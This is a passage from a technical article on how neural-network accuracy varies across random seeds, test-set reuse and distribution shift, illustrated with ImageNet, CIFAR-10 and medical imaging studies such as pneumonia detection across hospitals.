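|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a new sample, collected to match ImageNet) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (includes many sketch-like images) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 |

Because accuracy on drawings has a standard deviation of 0.257 points across runs, a group of 50 runs will typically include two networks that differ by more than a point. Jordan's results therefore agree with those of D'Amour and colleagues where their experiments overlap. On ordinary images, differences in accuracy between seeds are almost entirely test-set noise. On ObjectNet, both studies found real differences of about 0.2 points, although they used ResNets of different depths.

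Jordan's estimates also suggest that noise could partly explain the weak rank correlations, because a score whose variation is mostly noise can't correlate strongly with anything. For the 18-layer networks, the real spread in ImageNet accuracy is 0.034 points, compared with an observed spread of 0.118. Even a perfect relationship between true accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on another dataset would produce a correlation of at most 0.034/0.118, or about 0.29. The 0.22 that D'Amour and colleagues found for ResNet-50 on ObjectNet is therefore compatible with quite a strong underlying relationship. Jordan's larger sample suggests a weaker one, since the correlations between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the shifted sets were all below 0.1. In either case, validation scores can't be used to identify the better seed. These correlations are for runs of a single procedure, and accuracy varies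 far more between networks of different designs.

Natural shifts affect average accuracy much more than the seed does. The ResNet-50s scored 75.9% on ImageNet and 25.9% on ObjectNet. The comparison is rough because ObjectNet covers fewer classes, but it suggests that every run loses tens of points, while the runs differ from each other by a few tenths of a point. Choosing the best seed would therefore barely reduce the loss. The case for underspecification is stronger for severe pixelation, where the best and worst runs may differ by half the average accuracy, and for individual images, where half of the predicted ObjectNet labels change between runs.

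Neither study fully explains why runs differ more on shifted images. Jordan points to work by Cohen-Wang and colleagues showing that in logistic regression, the initial weights have more influence on inputs of a kind that was absent from training. For example, the corner pixels of the handwritten digits are always black, so the initial weights would matter more for an image with bright corners. ImageNet-V2 was meant to contain nothing new, whereas ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, which differ from photographs in ways that ImageNet hardly covers, and its variance is 13 times as large.

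The same pattern appears in speech recognition. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports how much a speech recognizer's word error rate varied across six seeds. The standard deviation was 1.1% of the mean on easy recordings from the training domain, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on a different collection. The seed that did best on the easy recordings did worst on the other collection, but six seeds are too few to show that such reversals are typical.

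Networks trained from different seeds can also differ widely on images from the same source, if the property measured isn't accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined certified robustness, which requires a mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot change its label. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation reached 28.8% and the best and worst networks differed by 83%. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of 50 ResNet-50s, whose ImageNet accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1% and a range of 0.5%.

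### One changed bit

A seed determines several random choices, and an obvious guess is that each contributes its own share of the variation. Summers and Dinneen, in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested this with the 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They varied one source of randomness at a time, kept the others fixed, and trained 100 networks for each row of the table:

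| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| The last bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Any one source of randomness produces nearly as much variation between networks as all the sources combined. So does changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs that differed by such a change, the accuracies were 0.18 percentage points apart after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. Both networks ended at about 90% accuracy, but with different weights.

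Summers and Dinneen attribute this to instability in training. Each gradient depends on the current weights, so a small difference in the weights changes the next step, and two training runs diverge over thousands of steps. The effect requires at least one hidden layer. When they changed one bit in a linear classifier, whose loss has no separate minima, training followed almost the same path and no test prediction changed. A network with a single convolutional hidden layer was already unstable.

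Random choices made later in training also produce differences. Runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then received different random choices varied almost as much as runs that differed from the beginning. The variation declined gradually as the identical period grew longer.

Jordan confirmed the main result but found that it depends on the length of training. In 4-epoch runs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 for all sources together. In 64-epoch runs, the two values were 0.158 and 0.160. After 128 epochs, multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001 produced a network that disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for runs with entirely different seeds. Jordan also lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether initial weights or data order matters more.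 Differences in training length may explain some of that disagreement.

Fixing the seed is of limited use because training is unstable. Fixing every source of randomness, including rounding, makes a run repeatable, but the resulting network is still an arbitrary draw from those the procedure could have produced. Fixing only the initial weights barely reduces the variation between runs.

### Separate solutions

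Two training runs can follow separate paths and still reach the same function, so instability alone does not determine how different the final networks are. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared the predictions of networks as well as their weights. Networks that differ only in the order of their filters make the same predictions, so this comparison does not count them as different. Networks trained from different random initial weights made clearly different predictions, while networks saved at different points of one run made similar predictions, even when their weights had moved a long way.

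Each solution lies in its own valley of the loss landscape, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes these valleys as separated by barriers of high loss. Deep ensembles average the predictions of several networks trained from different seeds, and this separation is the usual explanation for their success. If the networks all computed the same function, averaging them would change nothing.

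However, two findings together suggest that networks can disagree about many images without lying in separate valleys, although the experiments used different measures and settings. The first, described in *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), is that runs which separate after a certain point early in training stay in a connected region, even if they then see the images in different orders. Moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's does not raise the loss much. The second, from Summers and Dinneen, is that runs which separated after 50 epochs still showed nearly the full spread of accuracies.

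Researchers can also compare two classifiers by their decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible images where the predicted label changes. Somepalli and colleagues used these boundaries in 2022 to study whether a network trained twice learns the same function. Two networks' rate of disagreement is the share of images that lie between their boundaries.

Two networks that assign nearly the same labels can still differ in confidence. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, trained a small CNN 100 times per condition on two classes of CIFAR-10. For each test image, they took the difference between the two class scores, which is near zero when the network is unsure. They compared the distribution of these differences in one network with the distribution for the average of all the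 others. They measured the gap by the share of the network's values they had to discard before a statistical test no longer distinguished the two distributions.

Two networks with similar accuracy and similar disagreement with the average could differ on this measure because one was unsure about many more images. The networks also kept moving towards the average after their accuracy had stopped improving much. Early in training, Banerjee and colleagues could tell the sources of randomness apart, and initial weights seemed to contribute the least. By epoch 50, the sources were hard to distinguish, as in Jordan's longer runs.

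### The number of near-optimal networks and their disagreement

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested whether training procedures that return more near-optimal networks also produce more disagreement among them. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, the order of the data or the dropout pattern in each pool. They used 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, and dense networks on three datasets without photographs. For each pool, they counted the networks whose test accuracy was within a tolerance of the best one, and measured ambiguity as the share of test examples on which at least two of these networks disagreed.

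The two measures moved in opposite directions most clearly in the dense networks. Different initial weights usually gave fewer near-optimal networks than different data orders or dropout patterns, but more ambiguity. There were fewer because the accuracies were more spread out, which leaves fewer networks close to the best one even if those networks are very different from one another. On a dataset of spoken letters, with batches of 64, all the pools averaged about 86%, but the standard deviation was 1.7 points when the initial weights varied and 0.8 when dropout varied. The best of 100 normally distributed accuracies is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so about 3 of 100 networks would be within one point of the best when the initial weights varied, and about 10 when dropout varied.

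For the ResNets, the source of randomness mattered much less, which fits the results of Summers and Dinneen. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128, the pools all had an average accuracy of 86.0% or 86.1%, with standard deviations of 0.3 or 0.4 points. Apicella and colleagues still conclude overall that initial weights are the most influential source, but this conclusion rests mainly on the dense networks. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data, because they never trained both kinds of network on the same dataset.

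Ambiguity among the ResNets reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but generally stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 figure is high partly because an image counts as ambiguous if even one network disagrees. Two networks that each have 14% error can disagree on at most 28% of images, but a pool of 100 can disagree on many more in total. Ambiguity levelled off at moderate tolerances, so a fairly small group of near-optimal networks already showed most of the disagreement.

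Apicella and colleagues also compared which pixels the networks relied on, using several methods that score each pixel's contribution to a prediction. They compared two networks on an image only when both gave it the same label. The highest-scoring pixels tended to overlap less when the initial weights varied than when the data order or dropout varied, though this difference was weaker for the ResNets than for the dense networks' inputs. Including less accurate networks hardly changed the overlap on images.

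The count of near-optimal ResNets is less informative than it looks, because Apicella and colleagues measured accuracy on a single test set of 10,000 images. At an error of 14%, Jordan's formula for two classes, used here as a rough guide for ten, gives a standard deviation of 0.26 points from noise alone, which is most of the 0.3 to 0.4 points they observed on CIFAR-10. With a tolerance of a few tenths of a point, whether a network counts as near-optimal therefore depends largely on luck with the test images.

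## What a test score says about new data

Luck with the test images also matters when many research groups develop networks on the same test images, as they have for years with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. People usually conclude from a high score on such a benchmark that the network will be about as accurate on new images of the same kind, and more accurate than lower-scoring networks on images of a different kind.

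### Overfitting a test set by reusing it

Choosing a network by its test score violates a condition of Hoeffding's guarantee, but the best score among many networks overstates accuracy only slightly if all the candidates were fixed before testing. The best of the 1,000 coin-flipping classifiers from earlier will typically score about 51.6% on 10,000 test images, compared with a true accuracy of 50%.

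The harm is much greater if engineers use the scores to build the next classifier. For example, they could reverse all the answers of each of the same 1,000 classifiers that scored below 50%, then take a majority vote of all 1,000. After the reversals, each classifier is right on about 50.4% of the test images, but the majority vote is right on about 60%. On new images, the vote is still no better than guessing. Each score contained a little information about the test labels, and the vote combined it. Nobody builds image classifiers this way, but a decade of choosing architectures and learning rates by their scores on the same images could have a similar effect.

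### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

To find out whether it had, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedures that had produced the two test sets. They split the drop in accuracy from the old test set to the new one into three parts:

drop = (old test set − old distribution) + (old distribution − new distribution) + (new distribution − new test set)

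Each term is the network's accuracy on that set or distribution. The first difference is the effect of reuse, the second is the effect of distribution shift, and the third is sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error is within about 1 percentage point at 95% confidence.

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues took new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two of the researchers labelled the images, following the original instructions. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images. For ImageNet, the researchers collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals. Paid online workers saw grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it, out of at least ten.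 For each class, the researchers then chose ten photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original validation images. This gave the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2.

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the networks hardly changed:

| Network | Test set | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
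| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| cuda-convnet | CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test images went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet images. This is evidence against the idea that reusing the old images inflated the scores. Later networks came out of more rounds of tuning on those images, so reuse should have inflated their scores the most, and their advantage should have shrunk on new images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had already reported smaller drops in accuracy for newer networks in a first version of the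 experiment.

A slope above 1 doesn't show that better networks are more robust, however. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each network has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the probability of a correct label is Φ(s − τ). Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance v², then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(v² + 1)

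The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts accuracy to the probit scale, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% about 2. If the new images are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, every network's accuracy falls by the same amount on this scale.

Losses on the probit scale are nearly constant within each dataset. The three CIFAR-10 networks in the table lose 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45, and the three ImageNet networks lose 0.36, 0.34 and 0.31. A constant loss on this scale lowers accuracy by more percentage points for a network at 89% than for one at 98%, so slightly harder images are enough to produce a slope above 1. The most heavily tuned CIFAR-10 networks lose no more than the others, which is evidence against an effect from reusing the test set. On ImageNet they lose slightly more, so a small effect is still possible.

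Recht and colleagues also point out that reusing the test set might have inflated every network's score by about the same amount, which their comparison can't detect. They suggest two reasons why the inflation may have been small. Researchers mostly act only on scores that beat the previous best, which resembles a method Blum and Hardt designed to protect competitions from this kind of overfitting. The networks people train are also fairly similar, so researchers select from fewer distinct candidates than there are possible settings.

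### Noise in the matching of images

Much of the remaining drop depends on which photographs the workers accepted. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool and removed wrongly labelled images from each:

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original validation images | 73% | −11.8 points |
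| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

A small error in matching selection frequencies could therefore account for a large drop in accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found such an error in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten workers give a noisy estimate of how many people in general would select a photograph. The ImageNet images had already been filtered for clear examples, while the Flickr candidates had not. If an image from each source gets the same score from ten workers, the Flickr image is more likely to have scored high by chance.

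Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. That coin matches the rigged coins on this count, but its next ten flips will almost certainly include tails. In their simple model of the photographs, part of the new test set follows the intended distribution and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. The first part's share is n/(n + α + β), where n is the number of workers per image and α and β describe the pool. With ten workers and α = β = 2, about 71% of the images follow the intended distribution.

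They measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the first study had found a slightly higher average for the new images. Reweighting the new images by these measurements reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and a statistical model that accounted for this noise reduced the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Differences between workers, which the model doesn't include, might explain some of the remaining drop.

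The correction also changed the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). This removes one argument against overfitting by reuse, but it isn't evidence of it, since the skill model predicts a slope of about 1 for images of nearly equal difficulty. Unless the new photographs were easier in some other way, years of reuse inflated ImageNet scores by at most a few points. Engstrom and colleagues did not re-examine CIFAR-10.1. A benchmark score is thus good evidence of how networks rank on new images of the same kind, but the accuracy itself depends on details of collection and labelling that no one had thought important.

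### Accuracy on the line

The ranking often survives much larger changes. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on the training distribution with their accuracy on shifted data. On the probit scale, the points for many datasets fell close to a straight line. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

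| Training distribution | Shifted test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (ImageNet photographs in the same ten classes) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 (worst region) | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | The same objects with altered light and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
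| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a network's size, regularization, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it. Older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a separate line on the wildlife photographs, but followed the same line as other networks on the satellite images.

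Miller and colleagues prove that such a line appears in a simple case. Let each image be yμ plus normal noise of standard deviation σ in every direction, with a label y of +1 or −1. A linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1 then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Suppose the shift changes the signal to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the noise to γσ. Then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

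In d dimensions, the overlap θ·Δ between a random direction Δ and any given classifier is only about 1/√d. For images with thousands of pixel values, the last term therefore nearly vanishes, leaving a straight line. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 95% test accuracy falls to about 87% on the new data, and one with 80% falls to about 72%.

The proof requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier. The shift that tripled the risk of one random-feature network violated this condition because it was chosen to increase that network's risk. A shift that reverses a shortcut feature also violates it, because training has already pushed the weights towards the shortcut. The last term is then no longer small, and it varies between classifiers depending on how heavily they use the shortcut.

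The line also fails when a shift changes the pattern of variation in the images. Adding independent noise of equal strength to every pixel of CIFAR-10 gave an R² of only 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise of similar size with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images. The clearest exception was Camelyon17, in which a network looks for tumour tissue on slides from a hospital that supplied no training images. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training distribution, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, so random seeds alone don't explain it.

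### Agreement between networks

An engineer needs labels for the shifted images to fit the accuracy line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks give the same label also follows one, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the engineer can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted images from known accuracy on the training distribution. If the line has slope 0.9 and intercept −0.3 on the probit scale, a network with 95% accuracy on the training distribution should score about 88% on the shifted images.

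Agreement is least reliable under shifts that expose shortcuts, however, because two networks that rely on the same shortcut can make the same mistakes and keep agreeing while their accuracy falls. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting accuracy under shift, reports that current methods fail on datasets whose subgroups combine a class with a strongly associated but misleading attribute. The failure disappeared when the subgroups were the seven classes of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The rank correlation between agreement-based predictions and actual accuracy was between 0.84 and 0.92 for six of the classes and 0.68 for the other.

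### When higher accuracy goes with worse results under shift

The line can also slope downwards. Of the two skin-lesion predictors, the one that used the ink did better in training and worse after the shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in practice in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten CNNs that other researchers had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. With more epochs, accuracy on the training distribution rose slightly, while accuracy at the new hospital usually fell.

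The differences on the training distribution were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These covered a wider range and showed the pattern more clearly. Both accuracies rose together at first, but past a certain point any further gain on the training distribution came with a loss at the new hospital. They also found some inverse relations with ordinary training methods on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

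Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the inverse relation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on new data because of how those studies chose their models. When the team kept only the layers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten CNNs together, the falling lines disappeared, leaving a vertical streak of models with nearly equal accuracy in training and very different accuracy at the new hospital. Many benchmark studies keep the version of each network that scores best on the training distribution, which discards the networks that would reveal a trade-off. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how common inverse relations are.

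Overfitting can produce the same reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and irrelevant features together can make accuracy on the two distributions move in opposite directions. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift. The result is consistent with the regression on nearly collinear inputs, where fitting noise added little error in training but a great deal once the inputs no longer varied together.

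### Whether the benchmarks produce the line

The line appears often, even though shortcuts can do so much harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this to the benchmarks. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that a strong upward line should not appear when those conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier version of the work, describes such a shift as one that reverses or greatly weakens the shortcut's relation to the label. Most leading benchmarks show the line, so Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't measure the benefit of removing shortcuts. They recommend looking for events that naturally change the relation between shortcut and label,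 such as a pandemic.

A benchmark that leaves shortcuts intact is a poor test of a method for removing them, but it may still be a fair sample of the shifts that an engineer will meet. The line found by Miller and colleagues is useful evidence about shifts like a new year of satellite images, but it provides little evidence about a shift that breaks a shortcut.

A single line fitted to a whole shifted test set can also hide exceptions within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for groups of images on which higher accuracy in training predicted lower accuracy after the shift. Some of these groups contained more than half of the images. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives the example of chest X-ray models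 that improved overall but did worse on patients with pleural conditions. Because the search selects from so many possible groups, some will show a negative relation by chance. Groups whose images share a recognizable feature, such as X-rays of patients with pleural conditions, are more convincing than arbitrary ones.

### A trend across designs and scatter within one

Accuracy on the line may seem to contradict underspecification. If accuracy on the training distribution determines accuracy under shift, then equally accurate networks can't differ after the shift. But a strong trend across models of very different accuracy leaves room for scatter among models of equal accuracy. The figures in this table are invented. Each of four designs has three runs, which differ only in the random seed:

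| Design | Accuracy on the training distribution (every run) | Shifted accuracy, run 1 | Shifted accuracy, run 2 | Shifted accuracy, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 33% | 39% | 36% |
| B | 70% | 51% | 48% | 45% |
| C | 80% | 60% | 57% | 63% |
| D | 90% | 72% | 75% | 69% |

A straight line through the twelve data points has an R² of 0.97. Yet the runs of design D, which score equally in training, differ by up to six percentage points after the shift, so their training scores can't be used to pick the best one. R² is high because the designs' scores differ so much. With only three designs, scoring 88%, 90% and 92%, the same slope and scatter would give an R² of 0.39.

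The real fits also limit how large the scatter can be. Each point in the plots of Miller and colleagues is a single trained model, so variation between seeds lowers the R². With an R² of 0.995, the typical distance from the line is about 7% of the overall spread between models, so seeds matter little on CIFAR-10.1. Jordan found the same on ImageNet-V2. On Camelyon17, equally accurate models scatter so widely that the points don't form a clear line. A validation score is therefore a good basis for choosing between AlexNet and ResNet-152 for photographs like those in ImageNet-V2, but not for choosing among 50 copies of ResNet-50 to label pixelated images.

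## Medical imaging with new cameras, hospitals and patients

A hospital that installs a diagnostic network usually relies on a single trained copy, and may use it on images from scanners and patients unlike those in the training data. If the network then makes more mistakes than expected, the cause may be overfitting, underspecification, a structural failure or a mixture.

Many medical studies report the AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

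### Retinal photographs from a fifth camera

D'Amour and colleagues studied a CNN that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. One planned use was in places with too few doctors, so the network had to work with many kinds of camera. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it (trained it further) ten times on photographs from the United States and India, changing only the random initial weights at the fine-tuning stage. They then tested the ten networks on four camera types from the training data and a fifth type absent from that data.

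The AUC varied more between networks on the fifth camera than on the standard test set. D'Amour and colleagues compared the two standard deviations with a z-test (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). The fifth camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set. If all ten networks were equally good and their errors were independent, their AUCs would still vary about √(3,712/287) = 3.6 times as much on the smaller set. The test used jackknife standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each standard deviation but may not account for this expected increase, so the p-value may overstate the evidence.

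The calibration curves are more direct evidence. A network is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% probability of disease have it. D'Amour and colleagues plotted predicted against actual rates for two of the ten networks. The curves were nearly identical on each of the four known cameras but clearly different on the fifth. This is only one of 45 possible pairs, but it shows that two networks can differ systematically on the new images.

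Such a difference can matter even if both networks have the same AUC, which depends only on how well they rank patients. Suppose a clinic refers everyone who scores above 50%, and a score of 50% on the new camera means a true risk of 20% with one network and 80% with the other. The clinic would send many healthy people to a specialist if it used the first network, and miss many who are ill if it used the second.

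This is underspecification, since the networks had the same training and behaved alike on the known cameras. D'Amour and colleagues plotted each network's deviation from the average of the ten, so their comparison shows how much the networks differed from one another but not any loss of accuracy they shared.

### Skin conditions by skin type

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned ten copies of a network that identifies skin conditions from clinical photographs. They tested these on the ordinary test set rather than on images from a new camera or hospital. They divided the set by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and measured how much accuracy varied between the ten networks within each type.

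Accuracy on a small group varies more by chance, so they shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and recalculated the variance for each random group. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a variance at least as large as the real one:

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV shows any sign of a real difference between networks, and the evidence is weak because four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance about 11% of the time. The larger variation for type II could easily be noise. D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory.

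If the difference for type IV is real, it is underspecification without a distribution shift, because average accuracy over all patients doesn't determine accuracy on each skin type. An auditor might then find a large disparity between skin types in one copy and a small disparity in another copy trained by the same procedure.

### Diagnoses that depend on the seed

Even for patients from the original source, an individual diagnosis can depend on the random seed. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They used five medical datasets and four architectures (three CNNs and a vision transformer). For each of the 20 combinations, they fine-tuned 50 networks that differed only in the initial weights of the last layer.

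An image is unstable if the 50 networks do not all give it the same label. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for a CNN on photographs of blood cells to 50% for another CNN on breast ultrasounds. As with ambiguity, one network with a different label is enough to make an image unstable, so two networks drawn at random would differ on a smaller share of images.

Lockfisch and colleagues then compared a smaller and a larger version of EfficientNet, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights. The last column gives the change in the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed:

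| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in stable images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 11,959 | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 |
| Abdominal CT | 34,561 | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 |
| Retinal scans (OCT) | 97,477 | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 223,414 | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 |
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 |

The larger network was much more stable only where it was also much more accurate. This fits the earlier bound on disagreement, since networks that make fewer mistakes can disagree on fewer cases. The result also counts against the idea that more weights necessarily make predictions more arbitrary.

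The instability on breast ultrasounds probably has two causes. With only 546 training images, the networks get little information about difficult cases, and the seed then determines how each network labels them. Lockfisch and colleagues did not vary the training sample, so their experiment can't show how much of the instability more data would remove. They also did not test on images from new hospitals, where networks might disagree more.

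Lockfisch and colleagues' claim that nearly all the networks were statistically indistinguishable rests on a conservative test. They treated two networks as indistinguishable if the confidence intervals for their error rates overlapped. By that standard, a ResNet with 15 mistakes on the 156 ultrasound test images is indistinguishable from one with 33. The method also ignores the fact that all the networks saw the same images. McNemar's test, which compares two networks image by image, separated many more of them. On abdominal CT scans, for example, the interval method set apart only two of the 50 networks of one design, but by McNemar's test only 12% of the others were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. But picking the best of 50 exaggerates its lead. When they instead compared the others with the first network they had trained, 67% were indistinguishable from it.

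Some images received the same wrong label from all 50 networks. On chest X-rays, groups of ten networks were sometimes wrong even when all ten agreed. Comparing networks trained from different seeds cannot detect such errors, which could come from wrong labels in the data, a shared bias or a shortcut.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a CNN that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays works at other hospitals. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one CNN on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUC:

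| Training images | New patients from the training hospitals | The other training source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant: the two between NIH and Mount Sinai, one in each direction, and the drop from 0.931 to 0.815. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the test there could easily miss a moderate drop.

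The network trained on both sources looks much better than the other two, but its AUC was only 0.733 among NIH patients and 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients. The difference comes from the share of patients with pneumonia, which was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. A rule that gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would rank about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the high group, along with 20% of the other images. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

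½ + ½ × (0.92 − 0.20) = 0.86

Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 for this rule on the actual test set.

To use the rule, a CNN has to recognize the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Technicians place metal markers in the picture to show left and right, and these differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

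A network that can recognize the hospital doesn't necessarily use it to predict pneumonia, so they tested this directly. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but its distribution between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, new patients from both sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
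| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better at the source hospitals and generally worse in Indiana. When the source hospitals had equal rates of the diagnosis, the network's AUC was almost the same there as in Indiana.

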